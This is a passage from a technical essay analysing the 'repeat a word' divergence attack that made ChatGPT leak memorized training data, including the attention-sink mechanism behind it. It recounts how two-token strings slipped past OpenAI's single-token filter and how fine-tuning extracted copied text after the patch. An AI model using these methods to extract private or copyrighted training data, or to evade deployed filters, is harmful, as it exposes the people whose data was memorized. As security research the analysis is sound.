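About 36% of the discoverable sequences were also extractable, a large share for a method that uses no knowledge of the training data. The 618 sequences in the top right corner show that the standard test also misses some memorized text in base models. The researchers suspect this happens because the test always picked the most probable next token, so one wrong choice ended the match. The set must have been unusually rich in memorized text, since 30% of it was discoverable, compared with the usual estimate of about 1% for a whole training set.

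### Which words cause divergence, and when

Yona and colleagues propose that the model processes repeated tokens as if they were the first token. This explanation, like any other, has to fit several regularities found in the experiments.

In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, ChatGPT diverged, meaning it repeated the word for a while and then wrote something else, only when the word was a single token. When the word was more than one token, the model either kept repeating it correctly or replied that doing so would not be productive.

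They measured the effect more precisely on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because OpenAI's interface reported that model's probabilities but not the chat model's. For 40 words, they recorded the probability that the model would repeat the word again after a given number of repetitions. For single-token words, this probability dropped rapidly from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand.

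Random sampling could explain why the repetition ends, but not why the probability of another repetition drops suddenly. If that probability were a constant 99%, the model would have only an 8% chance of getting through 250 repetitions in a row (0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08), so most runs would end early without any special mechanism. But they would end at scattered points, whereas single-token words reach a stage where another repetition becomes almost impossible. The length of the text can't be the cause either, because several thousand repetitions of a two-token word make a far longer text than 250 repetitions of "poem".

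Even without an instruction to repeat, ChatGPT often diverged after fewer than 200 repetitions when the prompt contained only a single repeated token. This suggests that the run of identical tokens causes the divergence, rather than the meaning of "forever".

Single-token words also differ greatly in how much training text they elicit. ChatGPT produced over 164 times as much after repeating "company" as after repeating "know". Some words cause divergence less often, and some lead to less copying once the model has diverged. Both differences contribute to this ratio. A word's frequency does not obviously explain it. According to the 2025 version, "one" was among the productive words and "to" produced almost nothing, though both are very common.

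### An exception to the single-token rule

In April 2023, before Nasr and colleagues, engineers at Dropbox noticed the effects of repeated text while checking the security of their own products. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood found that multi-token strings could also make OpenAI's models produce apparently memorized text. They filled the prompt with thousands of copies of a two-token string, without asking the models to repeat anything.

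One repeated string contained "jq", the name of a data-processing program, and GPT-3.5 responded with text from that program's documentation. Another contained "maiden", and GPT-4 responded with a passage from Genesis about a young woman at a well. Both responses were related to the repeated string, so the models may have been writing about the words they were shown. ChatGPT's switch from repeating "poem" to writing a stranger's email signature is harder to explain that way.

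The evidence of copying is also weaker by the usual standard, which requires a match of at least 50 tokens. The four stretches that matched the documentation were 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens long. Breitenbach and Wood reach more than 100 tokens by adding them together. Copying is still the most likely explanation, because all four came from the same page.

When asked to repeat a two-token phrase, GPT-4 behaved as the single-token rule predicts and was still repeating it after more than 10,700 tokens, when the connection timed out. The rule therefore seems to hold for repetitions that the model writes, but not always for a prompt already full of them.

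### How OpenAI responded

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the problem on August 30, 2023, and waited 90 days before publishing. By then, according to Breitenbach and Wood, OpenAI had begun to reject prompts that repeated one token many times. About a week after publication, ChatGPT also began to respond with a warning when asked to repeat a word forever. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation of its terms* describes a test in which ChatGPT warned that such behaviour might break OpenAI's content policy or terms of service, although the terms did not explicitly forbid it.

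The filter detected only single tokens, so the two-token strings still got through in January 2024. Dropbox reported this on January 24, and by January 29 OpenAI had extended the filter to cover them. OpenAI also set a time limit on very long answers.

These measures block one kind of prompt but don't remove the text the model has memorized. Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that this text can also be extracted without repetition. They fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples of plain text continuation, then prompted it with ordinary snippets. Depending on the examples, between 4% and 17% of the tokens it produced were copied from texts outside those examples. For GPT-4, which they had been unable to exploit through repetition, the share was between 5% and 11% after the same fine-tuning. They conclude that OpenAI has patched the repetition attack, but that the general problem of divergence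 remains.

### Divergence with almost no copying

Nasr and colleagues told 12 open models to repeat a word, and all of them diverged at least some of the time. Size doesn't determine how often a model diverges. OPT 1.3B diverged in 32.3% of runs, while Pythia 1.4B, which is about the same size, diverged in 85.3%. But the models almost never went on to copy training data, which happened in less than 0.05% of cases in two Pythia models and less than 0.14% in LLaMA 65B.

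These rates are low compared with the baselines. When Pythia 6.9B continued snippets from Wikipedia, 0.548% of its tokens were copied. If its outputs after repeating a word are of similar length, and fewer than one in 2,000 contains a copied passage, then at most 0.05% of the tokens are copied, even if those outputs are copied entirely. The same reasoning gives at most 0.14% for LLaMA 65B, compared with 0.789% for snippets. Repetition therefore seems to lead to less copying than ordinary prompting in these open models. ChatGPT is the exception, and knowing why models stop repeating a word is not enough to explain why ChatGPT then copied so much.

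Google has since included the divergence test in its own reporting. For its *Gemini 2.5* technical report (2025), it ran 3,750 prompts, 30 for each of 125 single-token characters. The table compares the results with those from Nasr and colleagues for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Models | Runs that diverged | Copied share of the divergent text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | about 69% | about 0.2% |
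| Gemini 2.5 family | about 59% | about 0.2% |

The newer models diverged more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro but copied slightly less when they did. The copied text was often standard code or web content, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's copied passages came from only 23 documents. When the newer models did not diverge, they had often refused or misunderstood the request, so the divergence rates partly measure how readily a model starts repeating. The rates might also differ for whole words, since the choice of word mattered so much in ChatGPT.

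Later researchers have found the method unreliable. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports that asking a model to repeat a word often fails to cause divergence, and that much of the divergence it does cause is meaningless text rather than copying. Its experiments link copying to a state in which the model remains very uncertain about the next token for many tokens in a row, though this state does not guarantee copying.

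### Memorization in production models since 2025

On the standard memorization test, Google's newer models reproduce much less of their training data than its older ones. For *Gemini 2.5*, the company sampled more than 700,000 training documents, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. The Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models reproduced the text far less often than any earlier model in the comparison, even when the test allowed answers to differ from the original by up to 10%. Google's software found no personal information in the memorized outputs. These results call for caution, however, because the experiment with the two GPT-3.5 models shows that chat training can lower the score on this test without removing what the model has memorized.

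Other tests have found a great deal of memorized text in recent models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tried to recover fourteen books from four commercial models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet yielded the most text, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced parts of books without any special effort to bypass their safeguards. The researchers don't claim that Claude memorizes more than the others in general, because they tested few books and adapted the procedure to each model. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis that could reconstruct certain copyrighted books almost completely from models with public weights.

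Both findings can be right because memorization is very uneven. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), earlier estimates of the share of training sequences that language models memorize range from 0.1% to 10%. Models are more likely to memorize text that occurs many times in the training data, so a random sample of documents can give a low average even when a model has stored nearly all of a famous book.

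A model can also copy text that occurs only once in its training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined text that Comma, an open model, wrote without a prompt, and traced the longest copied passage in each output where that passage was at least 50 tokens long. The first 50 tokens of the passage typically occurred 25 times in the training data, but in 18% of cases they occurred only once.

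The results also depend on what researchers count as a copy. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that most studies accept only exact matches, so they exclude a copy with one changed word. A model's failure to reproduce a text does not show that the text was absent from its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains that models don't memorize everything they are trained on, and no single procedure extracts everything they have memorized.

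## The argument that repeated tokens are mistaken for the first token

In models with rotary encoding, the first token stands out because the causal mask leaves it nothing else to attend to. Yona and colleagues argue that a long run of one word has nearly the same effect. A "poem" that follows hundreds of others also receives almost nothing but the value of "poem", so the model processes it as if it began a text. The argument has five steps:

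1. The first attention layer recognizes the first token by its having nothing else to attend to.
2. At the end of a long run of one token, attention produces nearly the same output as for that token alone.
3. The sink neurons that amplify the first token therefore respond to the repeated tokens too.
4. The repeated tokens then attract attention as a sink does.
5. This disrupts the model so much that it stops repeating the word.

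Measurements in several models support the first four steps, with some exceptions. The main evidence for the fifth step, which would make the sink the cause of the failure, is a few printed outputs.

### Detecting a token on its own

Yona and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, a flat boundary separates the first attention layer's outputs for first tokens from its outputs for all later tokens. A single neuron in the first layer's MLP, number 912, divides the two groups without error.

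The separation comes from heads in which a token's query is almost perpendicular to its own key. The token's score with itself is close to zero, so any other token with a clearly positive score gets more attention. The first token can attend only to itself. The layer therefore detects a token with nothing but itself to attend to, which in ordinary text is only the first token.

A test by Kiya and colleagues suggests that the first layer is not enough. They repeated their experiment on token 16, but forced the token to attend only to itself in the first layer instead of in every layer. In Pythia 1B, the sink rate was 44.43%, compared with 47.03% when the restriction applied to every layer. In Llama 2 7B, the model for which Yona and colleagues developed their account, the rate was only 2.41%, compared with 83.97%.

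The second layer probably explains the gap. Llama 2's sink neurons are in that layer's MLP, which comes after its attention step, and in the first-layer test token 16 still mixed with other tokens during that step. Identical tokens don't have this problem because they supply each other with the same value in both layers. The objection therefore weakens the description of how Llama 2 detects its first token more than it weakens the argument about repeated words.

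### Why a run of one word resembles a single word

If a run of repeated tokens begins the text, every copy has exactly the same representation as the first token, as Gu and colleagues prove layer by layer. With rotary encoding, all the copies have the same value vector in the first layer, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. Every copy therefore gets the same attention output as the first token. The MLP turns equal inputs into equal outputs, so the copies leave the first layer identical, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

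Most prompts have an instruction, or at least a BOS token, before the run, so attention mixes the values of those earlier tokens with those of the repeated word. Yona and colleagues prove that the effect of this mixing fades as the run grows. When k prefix tokens are followed by n copies of a word, the hidden state of the last copy approaches the word's hidden state in a text containing only that word as n goes to infinity. This holds for a model with any fixed number of layers.

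The proof begins with one head in one layer. Let v be the value of the repeated word, v₁ to vₖ the values of the prefix tokens, and a₁ to aₖ the attention weights that the last copy gives them. The rest of its attention goes to the copies, which all have the value v. The head's output is therefore

o = a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ + (1 − a₁ − … − aₖ) v

For the word alone, the output is simply v. Subtracting it leaves

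o − v = a₁(v₁ − v) + … + aₖ(vₖ − v)

If no value vector is longer than r, each difference in brackets has length at most 2r, so the error is at most 2r times the prefix's total share of the attention.

That share must shrink as the run grows. Let δ be the difference between the highest and lowest attention scores. A prefix token's numerator in the softmax is at most exp(δ) times as large as any copy's, and the denominator includes n copies, so its weight is at most exp(δ)/n. With k prefix tokens,

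|o − v| ≤ 2rk · exp(δ) / n

This bounds the error in the attention output, before the MLP. The MLP can enlarge the error by at most a constant factor, so doubling the number of repetitions still halves the bound.

The published proof has an easily fixed gap in the step from one layer to many. It accounts only for the error in the last copy itself, but in the second layer the last copy also attends to early copies, whose hidden states are still far from that of the lone word. For any chosen tolerance, only a fixed number of early copies have hidden states that differ from the lone word's by more than that amount. These copies can be treated as additional prefix tokens, and their share of the attention also goes to zero. The theorem therefore holds, though convergence may be slower in deeper layers.

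### How many repetitions it takes

This result holds in the limit of infinitely many repetitions, so it doesn't guarantee that the effect appears within the longest text a model can process. If attention is even, 4 prefix tokens get 4/404 of the weight, or about 1%, after 400 repetitions. But if a single prefix token's attention score is 6 higher than the copies' scores, it gets as much weight as e⁶ ≈ 403 copies. It then takes about 403 repetitions to match that token's weight, and about 40,000 to reduce its share to 1%.

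Gaps of this size do occur. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) measured δ on about 4,000 tokens of computer code. The average was 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.82 across those of Gemma 7B, where the highest value was 32.74. The limit on attention weights comes from the same paper, which used it to show that no head can keep its attention focused on a few tokens as texts grow without end.

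Two value vectors can never differ by more than 2r, so the formula is informative only once its limit on the error falls below 2r. With four prefix tokens, this takes about 1,350 repetitions when δ = 5.82 and hundreds of trillions when δ = 32.74. These are worst cases, since the prefix need not have the highest score. But heads that favour other tokens will tend to score the prefix above the copies, which slows convergence in the layer where the argument begins.

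Only measurement can show how quickly real models converge. Yona and colleagues ran Llama 2 on "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla", each alone and then repeated up to 500 times after a BOS token and a short prefix. Within 500 repetitions, the first attention layer's outputs for the two cases became visibly closer. This supports the theorem for four tokens in one layer, which is the layer before the one containing the sink neurons.

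An earlier theorem supports the same conclusion. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) took a text, repeated its last token once more, and proved that the final hidden states of the two versions become arbitrarily close as the text grows, if the influence of position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, runs of the digit 1 that differed in length by one digit became almost indistinguishable at the model's numerical precision after about 50 tokens. Adding a comma after every third digit kept them distinguishable. When Gemini 1.5 was asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the row reached about 300 digits.

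Their result is that a run of 300 looks like a run of 301, but Yona and colleagues need the stronger claim that it looks like a run of one. Failures with repeated words also need not all come from lost information. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) studies models that miscount repeated tokens and, as its title indicates, finds a mismatch between the information in their hidden states and their answers.

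### Encodings that keep the first token distinct

The theorem assumes that position affects only queries and keys. Rotary encoding meets this condition, but GPT-2's learned absolute positions do not, so the copies of "poem" have different values in that model. The average of those values does not necessarily resemble the first copy's value.

Gu and colleagues confirmed the difference on texts of 64 identical tokens. GPT2-XL had a sink rate of 62.28% on the first token, not far below its 77.00% on ordinary text. The rate fell to 0.20% when they replaced the first token's position vector with the fifth's. When they swapped the two vectors, the sink moved to the fifth token, with a rate of 57.63%. The tokens were otherwise identical, so the position vector alone determined where the sink formed.

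Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, plotted attention in five models given repeated tokens. GPT-2 kept its sink, but Llama 2 did not, and neither did Bloom, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Gpt-oss kept a sink pattern despite its rotary encoding, and Fu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the learned bias in the model's softmax denominator.

A bias could give identical tokens different hidden states. Suppose the bias is 6 and every copy of the word scores 0. The first copy can attend only to itself among the tokens, and it receives 1/404.4 of the attention, or 0.25%. The head discards the rest. The 400th copy attends to 400 identical tokens, which together receive 400/803.4, or about 50%. The head's output is therefore 0.0025v for the first copy and 0.5v for the 400th, which have the same direction but differ 200-fold in length. The theorem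 does not cover such a model, because its proof assumes that the attention weights on the tokens sum to one.

This limit matters for gpt-3.5-turbo, the model in which Nasr and colleagues discovered divergence. OpenAI has not said how the model encodes position. If it uses learned position embeddings, as GPT-3 does, the theorem does not apply to it.

### The neurons that respond to repetition

To find sink neurons, Yona and colleagues ranked the neurons in an early MLP by how much each adds to the hidden state of the BOS token. They then set the activations of the top candidates to zero and kept the neurons whose removal sharply reduced the large norms of repeated tokens. The table numbers layers from one and gives the number of repetitions needed to produce a sink.

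| Model | Layer | Sink neurons | Repetitions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B | 3 | 7003 | 450 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 7890, 10411 | 1,000 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2 | 198, 2427 | 4,000 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2 | 7310, 8572 | 1,200 |

In all four models, the norm of the repeated token rises with the number of repetitions and approaches that of the BOS token. Yona and colleagues set the sink neurons to zero in Llama 2 and tested it on 1,200 repetitions of tokens such as "one", "the" and "dust". The norms of the BOS token and of the repeated tokens both dropped. Results were similar in the other models.

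The neurons were chosen for their effect on repeated tokens, so using that same effect to test them could be circular. But Li and colleagues and Mao and colleagues found several of the same neurons without using repetition. These include both Llama 2 neurons, and neurons 198 and 2427, which Mao and colleagues found in DeepSeek-R1 8B, apparently built on a Llama 3 model. The best-supported step of the argument is that the same few neurons enlarge the first token and the repeated ones, and that removing them removes both effects.

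The repetition counts in the table apply to runs that follow a prefix, where it takes hundreds or thousands of repetitions to dilute the prefix tokens. Without a prefix, the copies match the first token exactly and no build-up is necessary. Kiya and colleagues observed this in Llama 3.2 3B, where every position in a short run of identical tokens had massive activations.

### Attention divided among identical sinks

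In LLaMA 1 and Llama 2, Yona and colleagues found that repeated "the" tokens receive far more attention than other tokens, and about as much as the first token of an ordinary sentence. Gu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. On texts of one repeated token, the sink rate was 0% in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, though all three have sink rates above 92% on ordinary text.

Both results follow if every copy has become a sink. All the copies then have massive activations and nearly the same key, so attention is divided among them. If 64 identical tokens share it evenly, the first receives an average weight of 0.074. The sink rate is zero because it counts only individual tokens whose average weight exceeds 0.3.

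Gu and colleagues prove that this division is unavoidable in long runs. With rotary encoding, the scores between identical tokens still vary with distance, but only within a limited range. If ξ is the highest score that the lengths of the query and key allow, no token in a run of t copies can receive more than

e^(2ξ) / (e^(2ξ) + t − 1)

of the attention. With ξ = 1 and t = 64, that is 7.4/70.4, or 10.5%, and it falls towards zero as the run grows.

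The run as a whole can still act as a sink. Suppose a later token can attend to 400 copies that each score 6 and to ten ordinary tokens that score 0. The copies together receive 99.99% of its attention, but each gets only 0.25%, whereas a single copy would get 97.6%. The comparison by Yona and colleagues with an ordinary first token can therefore hold for the whole run, or for the scores before the softmax, but not for the attention weight of every copy, because the weights must sum to one.

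### What one different token does

Kiya and colleagues tested this division by putting one different token into a run. They used 64-token texts without a BOS token and chose the tokens at random 100 times for each pattern. The table gives the sink rate on the first token.

| Model | All identical | Different token first | Different token second | Different token third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.00% | 77.54% | 79.55% | 68.29% |
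| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00% | 77.40% | 80.42% | 68.76% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.00% | 54.82% | 54.04% | 41.79% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00% | 15.48% | 15.68% | 7.37% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.00% | 0.55% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the Llama and Qwen models, a single different token restores the ordinary sink. The tokens before it still have unmixed attention outputs and keep their massive activations. The tokens after it mix two different values, and their massive activations subside.

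The last column provides a check on the idea of divided attention. When the different token comes third, the first two tokens are identical and both should be sinks, so neither should receive much more than half of the attention. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 supports this. In Llama 2 7B, the rate on the first token drops to 8.43%, compared with 65.29% when the different token comes second and only the first token should be a sink.

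Differences in run length could reconcile these results with Yona and colleagues' argument. The two appear to conflict because, if one different token ends the effect for everything after it, a run that follows an instruction should never produce sinks. But Kiya and colleagues tested runs of up to 256 tokens, and Llama 2 needs about 1,000 repetitions according to Yona and colleagues. In the earlier example, a token that scores 6 higher than the copies still holds 61% of the attention at the end of a 256-token text, but only 29% after 1,000 repetitions and 9% after 4,000. The attention output could therefore be clearly mixed at the lengths Kiya and colleagues tested and nearly unmixed at the lengths Yona and colleagues report.

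If this is right, extending the same texts to several thousand tokens should bring the massive activations back in the late copies and reduce the sink rate on the first token to zero. The rate in Llama 2 does fall with length, from 89.31% at 16 tokens to 73.06% at 256 when the different token comes first. But sink rates also fall with length on ordinary text, so this is weak evidence that the massive activations are returning in the copies.

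Pythia 1B is an exception. It has a strong sink on ordinary text (73.37%) but almost none on any of these patterns. Kiya and colleagues found that the repeated tokens receive visibly more attention than the different one, as expected, but the effect never comes near the threshold.

### Whether the sink makes the model stop repeating

Sink-like attention does not by itself explain why a model would stop repeating the word. This could happen in two ways, which Yona and colleagues do not distinguish.

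In one explanation of the divergence, sink neurons write massive activations into the hidden state of the latest repeated "poem". Normalization then shrinks the rest of that state, including most of what identifies the word. Attention heads that would normally copy an earlier "poem" now have little information to match on, in either the query or the hundreds of keys. The model then continues roughly as it would after a BOS token, by starting a new text.

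The other would apply even to a model that had never developed sinks. According to the theorem, as a run of one repeated word gets very long, its final hidden state approaches that of the word alone. The model's predictions after many repetitions of "poem" must then approach its predictions after a single "poem". Few texts that begin with "poem" continue with "poem", so the probability of another repetition would fall.

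A patch that Yona and colleagues designed for Llama 2 could separate the effect of the sink neuron from that of averaging values, because it suppresses the neuron but leaves the averaging unchanged. While the model reads the prompt, the patch records the value of neuron 7890 at the second token, which doesn't normally trigger it. It then sets the neuron to that value at every later token, in both the prompt and the generated text. The first token keeps its own value and remains a sink. If the patched model kept repeating the word at lengths where the unpatched model stops, the sink neuron would have to be part of the reason the unpatched model stops.

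The printed evidence for this is two prompts, one repeating "poem" and the other repeating "company". The main text attributes the demonstration to Llama 2, but the appendix labels the examples LLaMA 1. For "poem", one of the two outputs drifts from "poem" to "poems", "poetry" and "rhymes", then repeats "rhyming" over and over. The other repeats "poem" a few more times and then loops through sentences about the United States in the 19th century. The patch evidently changes what the model writes, but neither output repeats the word without interruption, as the prompt asked. In the "company" example, the stray text is a column of the word "The" and a line of advertising for a "leading provider".

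Yona and colleagues tested much more thoroughly whether the patch does harm, by running the original and patched models on five standard tests. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Test | LLaMA 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
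| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| ARC (school science) | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

The paper calls these changes negligible, which is fair for the two Llama models. Mistral got worse on all five tests, by an average of 0.7 points, so the patch may slightly reduce its performance. The tests show that the patch does almost no harm on ordinary text. They don't show whether it prevents divergence, because none of them contains long runs of a repeated token.

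The ablation shows that sink neurons cause the large norms, but it doesn't show that large norms cause divergence, because Yona and colleagues measured norms in that experiment, not whether the model kept repeating. That claim therefore depends on the two printed examples, which make it plausible but don't establish it.

A stronger test would take little compute. Researchers could prompt a model with a few hundred different words and compare how often it diverges with the patch, without it, and with the same change to a randomly chosen neuron. They could also switch the sink neuron on during a short run of repetitions, when the model would otherwise keep repeating the word. If the model then abandoned the word after 20 repetitions, the averaging of values would be a very unlikely cause.

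Observed cases of divergence give mixed, indirect evidence for the argument. Yona and colleagues report that Pythia 12B produced a paragraph about 3D printing after only 50 repetitions of "as". This fits the argument if nothing came before the run, because every copy would then have an unmixed output. The same result would be hard to explain if the run followed a long instruction. OPT 1.3B is a clearer problem because it diverged in tests by Nasr and colleagues even though it uses learned positions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It did diverge far less often than Pythia 1.4B, which uses rotary encoding. Mistaking repeated tokens for the first one may therefore make divergence more common, but a model can evidently diverge without making that mistake.

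### Words and models that do not fit

In Llama 2, long runs of "Another", "bit" and "dust" created no sinks. This is puzzling, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that nearly every token develops massive activations when it comes first, and the exceptions were mostly rare characters. If "dust" becomes a sink at the start of a text, the theorem implies that a long enough run of "dust" must produce one too. Perhaps some heads score the prefix so far above "dust" that 1,200 repetitions are too few. Measuring those scores would show whether this is the reason, and whether the gap predicts how many repetitions each word needs.

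Words of more than one token fit the argument better. When a two-token word is repeated, the attention output approaches a mixture of two values, however long the run is. In the cone model described earlier, with α = 0.5 and even attention, this mixture has length √(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) ≈ 0.79, compared with 1 for an unmixed output. The run therefore never comes to resemble a first token, which would explain why ChatGPT kept repeating such words correctly. But the argument doesn't explain why prompts full of two-token strings still made OpenAI's models diverge in Breitenbach and Wood's tests, unless the mixture is sometimes close enough to a first token's output.

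Yona and colleagues also found that some combinations of different tokens have a similar effect, so a filter that detects only repetition doesn't fix the underlying weakness.

The account of the first layer has the narrowest support, because Yona and colleagues found sink neurons in all four of their models but found heads that separate first tokens by favouring other tokens in Llama 2 alone. The rest of the argument does not depend on those heads. It requires only that the copies share one value, as the theorem assumes, and that the sink neurons respond to an unmixed output, whichever early layer produces it.

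It is also unclear how far the argument extends to repetition in general. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) studies passages that occur several times in a prompt and finds an effect that resembles an attention sink. But the effect arises in a repeated passage rather than at the start of the text, and the paper does not claim that the mechanism is the same.

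## Does the sink explain the leaked training data?

The argument that a model treats repeated tokens like a first token explains, at best, why it stops writing "poem". It doesn't explain why ChatGPT then printed a stranger's email signature, and Yona and colleagues concede that it "remains unclear" how sinks lead to leaked training data. But their theorem suggests a route, similar to one Nasr and colleagues had already proposed.

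### From a lone word to a new text

The theorem implies that the last "poem" in a long run of repeats has nearly the same hidden state as a "poem" that opens a text, so the model should predict the same continuation for both. It learned those predictions in pre-training, from raw text with no instructions or dialogue around it. A chat model in this state would write whatever its pre-training text makes likely, which is sometimes a passage it has memorized.

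"New document" describes this state only loosely, because training chunks can start anywhere in a document. Unless a BOS token opens every chunk, a chunk that starts with "poem" usually starts mid-document, and the model learns what tends to follow "poem" without seeing the earlier text. Leaked passages should then begin anywhere in their source, not mostly at the top. ChatGPT's leaks included copyright notices, which open many code files, and an email signature, which closes an email. Nasr and colleagues matched the passages against 9 terabytes of stored text, so they could check where each passage begins in its source without querying ChatGPT again.

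The reset also has to last beyond the final "poem", which is the only position the theorem covers. Once the model has written a different word, it can attend to the instruction before the run. If the repeated tokens have become sinks, they could contribute to the leak by drawing attention away from that instruction. Suppose an attention head gives the instruction's key token a score of 10 and the BOS token, an ordinary sink, a score of 6. The instruction then gets e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁶), or 98% of the attention. With 400 added copies of "poem" that act as sinks and also score 6, the instruction's share falls to 12%. If the copies are ordinary tokens that score 0, its share falls only to 96%.

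These scores are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones after a model diverges. But sinks have short value vectors, so a run of them would take up the attention and contribute almost nothing, much as a BOS token does. The model would then write as if it were at the start of a document. Breitenbach and Wood got GPT-3.5 to ignore a question that came before a long run of "dog", which is consistent with this explanation, but a model that favours recent text would also ignore the question.

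### The end-of-document hypothesis

The explanation proposed by Nasr and colleagues involves a different token, which developers put at each boundary between training documents. The model learns to disregard whatever came before it. A user who could insert this token might make ChatGPT drop the conversation and begin a new document. OpenAI doesn't let users insert it, but Nasr and colleagues suspect that a long repetition has a similar effect.

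They looked for the effect in LLaMA 7B, where the BOS token plays the corresponding role. They prompted the model with one token repeated many times and measured the cosine similarity between the last-layer query at each position and the BOS token's query. Over 100 samples, the repeated token's queries rapidly approached the BOS query as the number of repetitions grew, but the queries in text the model generated freely from a random prompt did not.

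A BOS token presumably preceded the repeated tokens. If nothing had preceded them, every copy would have had the same query from the start under rotary encoding, and the similarity would have stayed constant.

Nasr and colleagues infer that the model also predicts much the same next token after the repeated tokens as after the BOS token. That is plausible, but a query only determines where the last layer attends. The model makes its prediction from the hidden state after that layer has added its attention and MLP outputs, and cosine similarity ignores differences in vector length. Comparing the predicted probabilities after BOS with those after 500 copies would have been a more direct test.

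### One explanation or two

The two proposals differ on whether the last "poem" comes to resemble a boundary token or a "poem" at the start of a text. This difference hardly matters through most of a Llama model, because the BOS token and an ordinary first token develop the same massive activations. When Kiya and colleagues separated the two, both became sinks, so tokens can evidently reach the same state in two ways.

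The model's states for different repeated words could become distinguishable at the end of the network. In Llama 2 7B, the second-to-last layer cancels the massive activations, leaving whatever information the state still holds about the repeated word. If it holds any, the text the model writes next should be related to that word; otherwise, the choice of word should have no influence on the text.

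The leaks suggest that the repeated word still has some influence after the model diverges. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, prompts that repeated "book" or "poem" produced paragraphs from novels and complete poems, and sexual words produced explicit text. When Yona and colleagues gave LLaMA 1 a run of "company", its output included a company's advertising. Some words also led to less copying of training data than others, even after the model had diverged. A pure reset to a document boundary would erase that difference. But "poem" also produced the email signature, so the word's influence can be weak.

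I would therefore treat these as one explanation, with the lone word as the more accurate description where the two differ. The end-of-document version is more general because it doesn't depend on how the resemblance arises. It could hold in a model with learned positions, where the theorem doesn't apply.

### A reset without a leak

The most direct evidence of a reset comes from LLaMA 7B, which leaked no training data in these tests. A repeated token's resemblance to a BOS token is therefore not enough to make a model output training data.

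The model may have had little to recite in that state. It copied 0.294% of its tokens when continuing snippets from Wikipedia, but a snippet steers a model towards pages that exist in many copies on the web, and a reset does not. The right baseline is text that the model writes from the BOS token alone. If LLaMA copies just as rarely there, the reset accounts for everything it does after a long repetition. If it copies more, then a long repetition puts the model in a worse state than the start of a document does. The LLaMA 1 outputs that Yona and colleagues print suggest the worse state, since most end in loops, which contain nothing to match against the web.

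Yona and colleagues say that models other than ChatGPT also output their training data under repetition. Their example is a paragraph on 3D printing that Pythia 12B wrote after 50 repetitions of "as", which they compare with a web page from the model's training set. Both texts say that one makes a digital model and then slices it into layers. The longest run of words they share, "model is then sliced into", is five words long, while the usual standard requires a match of 50 tokens. A model whose training data included a dozen other pages about 3D printing could have written the paragraph.

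The example doesn't establish a sink either. It shows Pythia 12B diverging into fluent text, but Yona and colleagues did not measure sinks in that model. In the four models where they did, a sink took at least 450 repetitions to form.

### Strings of two tokens

Unmixed attention outputs would explain why ChatGPT never diverged when asked to repeat a word of several tokens, but this is an inference from the theory, and Yona and colleagues did not test it.

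The two-token strings that Breitenbach and Wood found later may not be the counterexamples they appear to be. The replies to "jq" and "maiden" were related to those strings, and a chat model that receives only one string can write about it without any reset.

When they placed 3,500 copies of the single-token word "accomplishment" before a question about the context provided, GPT-3.5 wrote unrelated text about the health of dogs. The two-token strings had led to related text, as one would expect if only a repeated single token caused a reset. Three prompts are far too few to establish a pattern, but testing a few hundred strings of each kind on open models would take little compute.

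### Whether the account applies to ChatGPT

OpenAI has not published the architecture of gpt-3.5-turbo. Gu and colleagues report that its predecessor, GPT-3, learns a vector for each position. If gpt-3.5-turbo does too, the theorem doesn't cover it, and the sink may well stay on the first token, as it did in GPT2-XL.

The evidence that repeated tokens turn into sinks comes from other kinds of models, Qwen3 4B and Bloom, which don't add position vectors. Fu and colleagues measured their hidden states, queries, keys and values. On ordinary text, the sink token's hidden state and value have distinctly low variance. When one token is repeated, the lengths and variances become nearly uniform across positions, so every copy looks like a sink token.

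ChatGPT's behaviour is only weak evidence about its architecture. The sudden drop after about 250 repetitions, seen only with single-token words, roughly fits the theorem. But OPT 1.3B, which uses learned position embeddings, also diverged in about a third of runs.

The theorem's limit on the error grows with the number of tokens before the repeated run and shrinks with the number of repetitions. If 1,000 tokens of ordinary text came before the run, the model should therefore need many more repetitions to diverge. Outsiders could check this prediction, although OpenAI's filters now make that harder, and OpenAI could run the test on its own models in an afternoon.

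### Memorized text that chat training hides

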